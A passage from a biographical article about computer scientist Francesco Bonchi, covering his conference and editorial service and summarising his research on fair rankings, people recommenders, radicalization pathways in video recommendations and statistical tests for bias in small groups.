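| 2018 | ECML PKDD | Program chair |
| 2018 | DSAA, the IEEE's data science conference | General co-chair |
| 2019 | DSAA | Program chair |
| 2023 | ECML PKDD, in Turin | General chair, with Elena Baralis |
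| 2024 | KDD, in Barcelona | General chair, with Ricardo Baeza-Yates |

In 2018 he was also a chair for social network analysis and graph algorithms at the Web Conference and received DSAA's service award. He has sat on the steering committees that oversee DSAA and ECML PKDD from year to year.

The two most recent events took place in the cities where he has spent most of his career since Pisa. The ECML PKDD 2023 proceedings filled seven volumes, five of research papers and two of applied work and software demonstrations. KDD 2024 was the thirtieth edition of the conference, where he had presented the tax audit paper 25 years earlier. His co-chair, Baeza-Yates, had headed the Yahoo lab in Barcelona. According to dblp, Bonchi published no paper at either conference in the year he chaired it. Whether or not this was deliberate, it avoided any suspicion that reviewers had favoured the chair.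 In 2025 he had three papers at KDD and one at ECML PKDD.

His editorial work for journals is also mostly in data mining. Sapienza's biography names him as an associate editor of *ACM Transactions on Knowledge Discovery from Data* (TKDD), *ACM Transactions on Intelligent Systems and Technology* (TIST) and the *International Journal of Data Science and Analytics* (JDSA). He also sat on the editorial board of *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery* (DMKD). An associate editor typically finds reviewers for a paper and recommends whether to accept it. Bonchi has published in all four journals. The biography still lists him at ISI, so he may since have given up some of these positions.

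The biography also lists two advisory boards. One was for a machine learning centre in Germany's Rhine-Ruhr region, and the other for RAIS, a European doctoral training network on analysing data from sports devices in real time.

His research shifted from privacy to the effects of social media, and some of his later service to the field did too. He was one of seven editors of the proceedings of a workshop on misinformation in social networks at the 2021 Web Conference.

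## Research on fairness, recommender systems and polarization

In August 2016, Bonchi taught a tutorial called *Algorithmic Bias* at the KDD conference with Sara Hajian and Carlos Castillo. Hajian was a researcher at Eurecat, where Castillo, a co-author from Bonchi's years at Yahoo, directed data science research. The tutorial covered software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Such software can discriminate without anyone intending it, because it learns from past decisions that may have been unfair. Deleting gender from the data may not help, since other details, such as a career break, can reveal it.

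An algorithm should not disadvantage protected groups, which are defined by traits such as gender or ethnicity. Hajian and colleagues divided the research into two parts. Discrimination discovery means searching records of past decisions for unfair treatment of these groups. A bank's files might show, for example, that it refused loans to women more often than to men with the same income and debts. Pedreschi, Bonchi's former colleague in Pisa, had co-written an early paper on this in 2008. Fairness-aware data mining means building models that do not discriminate even when the data are biased. A developer can correct the training data, build a fairness condition into the learning algorithm, or adjust the model's results afterwards.

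### Fair rankings

In *FA\*IR*, Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017), including Bonchi and Castillo, presented an algorithm that corrects a finished ranking of people, such as a list of job candidates. On the German job site XING, they found only one woman among the first ten copywriters, although women made up more than a quarter of the first 40. They therefore required a fair share of protected candidates at every point where a recruiter might stop reading.

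The test compares the list with coin tosses. Suppose the target share is p, and the first k places contain m protected candidates. The chance of getting m or fewer by tossing a coin that picks a protected candidate with probability p is

F(m; k, p) = Σ C(k,i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to m

If this chance is 10% or less, the list fails. With a target of 0.5, the chance of no protected candidate in the first three places is 12.5%, so the list passes, but the chance of none in the first four is 6.25%, so it fails. The first four places therefore need at least one protected candidate, the first seven at least two, and the first ten at least three.

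A list has to pass the test at every length, so a fair list has many chances to fail by bad luck. If a fair coin decides each place, 6.25% of lists fail at the fourth place, and about 13% have failed somewhere by the ninth. Zehlike and colleagues calculated the chance of failing anywhere and lowered the threshold for each test until that chance was 10%. Standard corrections for independent tests would have been too strict, because these tests overlap (the first ten places include the first nine). For a list of 100 with a target of 0.5, the threshold falls to about 2%, and the first protected candidate can come as late as sixth instead of fourth. In a list of 1,000, the first can come as late as seventh. The correction therefore weakens the rule at the top of long lists, where recruiters look most.

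To build a fair list, the algorithm sorts protected and other candidates separately by score. It then fills each place with the best remaining candidate, or with the best remaining protected candidate if the test requires one. The table shows some of the results. Quality is measured by NDCG, a standard measure that gives more weight to the top places and equals 1 for a list sorted by score alone.

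| List | Protected group | Share by score alone | Share after correction | Quality | Places lost by the worst-treated person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 US defendants rated least likely to reoffend | African Americans | 25% | 46% | 0.986 | 319 |
| 100 best German credit ratings | Under 35 | 24% | 50% | 0.991 | 30 |
| 100 best German credit ratings | Under 25 | 9% | 15% | 0.998 | 7 |
| 1,500 best US college admission test scores | Women | 49% | 57% | 1.000 | 365 |

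Across all the experiments, quality stayed between 0.986 and 1.000. But if the score underrates a protected group, some of the measured loss in quality isn't real. The algorithm can't detect this, so the user has to judge whether the original ranking is unfair and choose the target. It also handles only one protected trait at a time. *Fairness in Aggregation* (2026) addresses a related problem, with an efficient method for combining several rankings into the best possible fair top-k list.

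### Fairness to individuals

The last column of the table shows individual losses that an average hides. A quota can push one person down by hundreds of places while barely changing the quality of the list. That person may accept the quota and still ask why someone else could not have been moved down instead.

In *Maxmin-Fair Ranking*, García-Soriano and Bonchi (2021) proposed drawing the ranking at random from several that satisfy a quota, with the odds chosen so that the person who does worst on average does as well as possible. In their example, four men and four women compete, and from third place onwards, men and women must each make up about half of the people listed so far. Sorted by score, the men come first, second, fourth and fifth.

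| Man's place by score | Place in the best single ranking | Average place in the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 5 | 4.75 |
| 5 | 7 | 5.75 |

The men lose three places in total either way. With the single ranking, two men lose all three places between them, while with the lottery each man loses three quarters of a place.

There are far too many valid rankings to list, so the algorithm builds the lottery one ranking at a time. Roughly, it gives more weight to the people doing worst, finds the best valid ranking under those weights, and adds it to the lottery. García-Soriano and Bonchi proved that this method can reach the exact optimum in reasonable time. They also proved that, within a group, someone with a higher score never gets a worse average place than someone with a lower one.

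They tested the method on the 1,000 top-scoring men and 1,000 top-scoring women in an Indian engineering entrance exam, where four women had made the top 100. With a quota of about 30% women throughout the list, the worst-off person lost 358 places in the best single ranking and 186 on average in the lottery. The lottery lowered the quality of the ranking by about 0.9%.

A random draw works well for a recruitment site that runs the same search thousands of times, because the luck evens out. It is less satisfying for a single university admission, where the procedure is fair before the draw but a candidate can still lose to someone in the same group with a lower score. García-Soriano and Bonchi suggested publishing the odds and drawing in public, which would at least let candidates check the procedure.

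### People recommenders

A recommender system is software that chooses which items or people to suggest to each user. Bonchi, Castillo and Francesco Fabbri, a doctoral student in Barcelona, studied systems that suggest people to follow. These systems matter for fairness because people they never suggest gain fewer followers and less attention.

The results depend on homophily, which the group measured as

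homophily = share of a group's links that stay inside the group − the group's share of all users

If a minority makes up 30% of users and 72% of its links stay inside the group, its homophily is 0.42. A negative value means the minority's members link to the majority more than expected by chance.

In *The Effect of Homophily on Disparate Visibility of Minorities* (2020), Fabbri, Bonchi and colleagues studied a single round of suggestions and found that homophily strongly affected each group's visibility. But people accept some suggestions, and the new links influence what the system suggests next. In *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems* (2021), Fabbri, Croci and colleagues simulated 20 such rounds. They started with 500,000 users of Tuenti, a Spanish social network, and changed some links and group labels to vary homophily and minority size. In each round, a fifth of the users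 received three suggestions each, all friends of friends, and accepted one on average.

A homophilic minority appeared in more than its share of the suggestions, and a minority that mostly linked to the majority appeared in less than its share. With collaborative filtering, which suggests people by finding patterns in who follows whom, a homophilic minority's advantage grew quickly and then levelled off. With a random-walk method like the one behind Twitter's suggestions, the advantage kept growing through all 20 rounds. Suggesting people by shared contacts, or picking friends of friends at random, changed little.

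Fabbri and colleagues concluded that homophily mainly determines how fast the gap grows, while the minority's size mainly determines how large the gap becomes. Their discussion of the detailed results describes the opposite, so it is safer to say only that both matter.

Even when a group is favoured, most of the advantage may go to a few of its members. In a network with a homophilic minority of 10%, the most-followed 1% of that minority received more than three quarters of the minority's exposure after five rounds.

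In *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization* (2022), Bonchi, Cinus, Minici and Monti simulated suggestions of people to connect with, and combined them with a model of how people influence each other's opinions. They found that the suggestions could help create echo chambers and polarization if the network was already highly homophilic, meaning that people were mostly connected to others like them.

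### Radicalization pathways

Bonchi, Fabbri and Castillo then turned from suggested people to suggested videos. *Rewiring What-to-Watch-Next Recommendations to Reduce Radicalization Pathways* (Fabbri, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a prize-winning paper at the 2022 Web Conference, examines how a platform could change only a few recommendations to make it easier for users to leave a run of extreme videos.

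They treated each video as a node, linked it to the videos recommended beside it, and labelled it harmful or neutral. A simulated viewer moves between videos at random, favouring links near the top of the recommendation list. A harmful video's segregation score is the average number of harmful videos a viewer who starts there watches before reaching a neutral one, counting the starting video.

Suppose two extreme videos, A and B, each link first to the other and second to a neutral video, and viewers choose the first link 90% of the time. Both have a score of 10, because a viewer has a one in ten chance of reaching a neutral video at each step. If the platform replaces A's link to B with a link to a second neutral video, A's score falls to 1. B's score falls to 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, although its own links have not changed.

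The aim is to reduce the highest score in the network with a fixed number of replacements, while keeping each list of recommendations at least, say, 90% as relevant as before. Finding the best set is NP-hard, and so is getting within any guaranteed factor of it. The group's algorithm therefore makes one replacement at a time. If u is the video whose list changes, v the harmful video it stops recommending, and p the probability of following that link, the score of a harmful video h falls by

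f(h,u) × z(v) / (1/p + f(v,u))

Here f(h,u) is the average number of times a viewer starting at h passes through u, and z(v) is the segregation score of v. The formula favours links that many viewers pass through and that lead to videos that are hard to leave. The algorithm makes the replacement that most reduces the highest score, updates all the scores and repeats.

Fabbri and colleagues tested the method on YouTube videos that earlier researchers had classified by political community, counting the "alt-right", "alt-lite" and "intellectual dark web" as harmful. With ten recommendations per video, 50 replacements reduced the highest score by nearly 80%. With five recommendations per video, 10 replacements reduced it by more than 40%, but progress stopped after about 30 because further changes would have made the lists too irrelevant. On four collections of news articles labelled reliable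 or unreliable, 20 replacements reduced the highest score by at least 60%.

The model's simulated viewer behaves very differently from real people. In the networks with ten recommendations, the highest starting score was about 719, so even after an 80% cut the simulated viewer would watch more than 140 harmful videos in a row. Real people stop, search for something else, or choose a video because they already agree with it. The model also keeps the recommendations fixed, and the group estimated the lists from collected data instead of using the ones YouTube showed to particular users.

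The simulations are therefore useful for comparing algorithms under the same assumptions, but they cannot show how many people a platform radicalizes or whether a neutral link would change anyone's mind. The same limits apply to the studies of algorithms that suggest people to connect with. Fabbri, Croci and colleagues tried several rules for accepting suggestions and got similar results, but users did not prefer their own group under any of them, and no links formed or disappeared outside the recommender. Testing the effect on people would require an experiment on a real platform that measured what users did and, for radicalization, what they believed.

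Before Intesa Sanpaolo announced CENTAI, the bank's Innovation Center supported Bonchi's work on the lottery, the 20-round simulation and the video study. According to the acknowledgments, the funders had no role in designing the studies or deciding to publish them.

### Testing for bias in small groups

More recently, Bonchi has worked on how to tell whether a system is biased. An auditor typically compares the rate of favourable decisions in a group with the rate for everyone else, and reports a problem if the gap exceeds a fixed limit, such as 10 percentage points. This applies the same limit to a group of ten people as to one of 10,000. The problem gets worse when auditors combine traits, because the data may include very few women over 65 from a particular ethnic minority, for example.

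Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, a paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, replaced the fixed limit with a statistical test. For large groups, they calculate a 95% confidence interval:

gap ± 1.96 × √( r(1 − r)/n + s(1 − s)/m )

Here r and n are the group's approval rate and size, and s and m are the same figures for everyone else. If the interval excludes zero, the test reports a violation. Suppose a bank approves 50% of a group's applications and 60% of the applications from 10,000 other people. If the group has 80 members, the interval runs from −0.21 to 0.01, so chance could explain the gap. If it has 2,000, the interval runs from −0.12 to −0.08, so chance is a poor explanation.

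The formula is unreliable for very small groups. If a system refuses both members of a group of two, r is zero, the first term under the root disappears, and the result looks almost certain. Ferrara and colleagues therefore use a Bayesian method when fewer than 30 people fall into any of the four categories (approved or refused, inside or outside the group). It first treats all combinations of the four proportions as equally likely, then updates their probabilities with the observed counts and draws many plausible values of the gap. The middle 95% of those values form the interval.

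The table compares the methods on predictions of who earns more than $50,000 a year, based on US census data.

| Group | People | Large-group formula | Bayesian method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18 recorded as "other" race | 2 | −0.204 to −0.192 | −0.190 to 0.488 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −0.271 to 0.041 | −0.176 to 0.176 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −0.130 to −0.097 | −0.127 to −0.097 |

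Some groups are too small for bias to be detected, however their members are treated. If a system refuses 30% of people overall, a violation can be detected in a group of ten only if at least six are refused. If it refuses 90%, the group must have at least 35 members, even if all of them are refused.

In the experiments, fixed limits flagged bias in small groups where chance could explain the gap, and missed smaller but statistically clear gaps in large groups. For some small groups in US data on reoffending, the fixed limit's result changed in about half of 20 random splits of the data, while the new test's result was the same in every split.

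If the test consistently finds "no violation" for a small group, the data cannot show unfair treatment, but the group may still be treated unfairly. In a very large group, the test can report a gap too small to matter. The procedure also tests each group separately at the 5% level, so an audit of 40 groups would raise about two false alarms on average even if the system treated all of them equally. Zehlike and colleagues had corrected for the same problem in rankings.

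Antonio Ferrara has worked with Bonchi on other kinds of fairness, including in route recommendations that keep sending people past the same places. Ferrara (2026) thanks Bonchi for guidance in the final years of the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* at Graz University of Technology. The thesis includes CONDOR, a method for auditing rankings whose formula is secret, which appeared at the database conference VLDB in 2026. CONDOR removes the part of a ranking that relevant features such as education can explain, then tests whether the rest still depends on a protected trait.

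In his work on influence at Yahoo, Bonchi studied how to choose the people who would start a trend. In a KDD 2025 paper, he, Coppolillo and others turned to the content itself, using language models to write posts that attract engagement. *Designed to Spread* (2025) cites this paper as an exception in a field where most research generates content without considering how it will spread.

### Public positions

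Bonchi's public positions on data come mainly from texts he signed with others. In 2019 he and several other researchers produced a text for a panel on responsibility for data at the database conference SIGMOD. In 2020 he signed *Give more data, awareness and control to individual citizens*, the COVID-19 proposal by 40 researchers. He was willing to support both texts, but it is unclear from them which arguments were his.

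According to the 2020 text, only individuals should be able to collect detailed records of their own movements and of the devices that came near them. They would keep these records in a personal software environment, on their phone or online, and could share what was needed with the health authorities if they tested positive. The software could also combine the records with official information about risky areas to warn them of possible exposure. *Digital Ariadne* (2020), a phone app proposal from the same month, adopted this approach as an alternative to mass surveillance.
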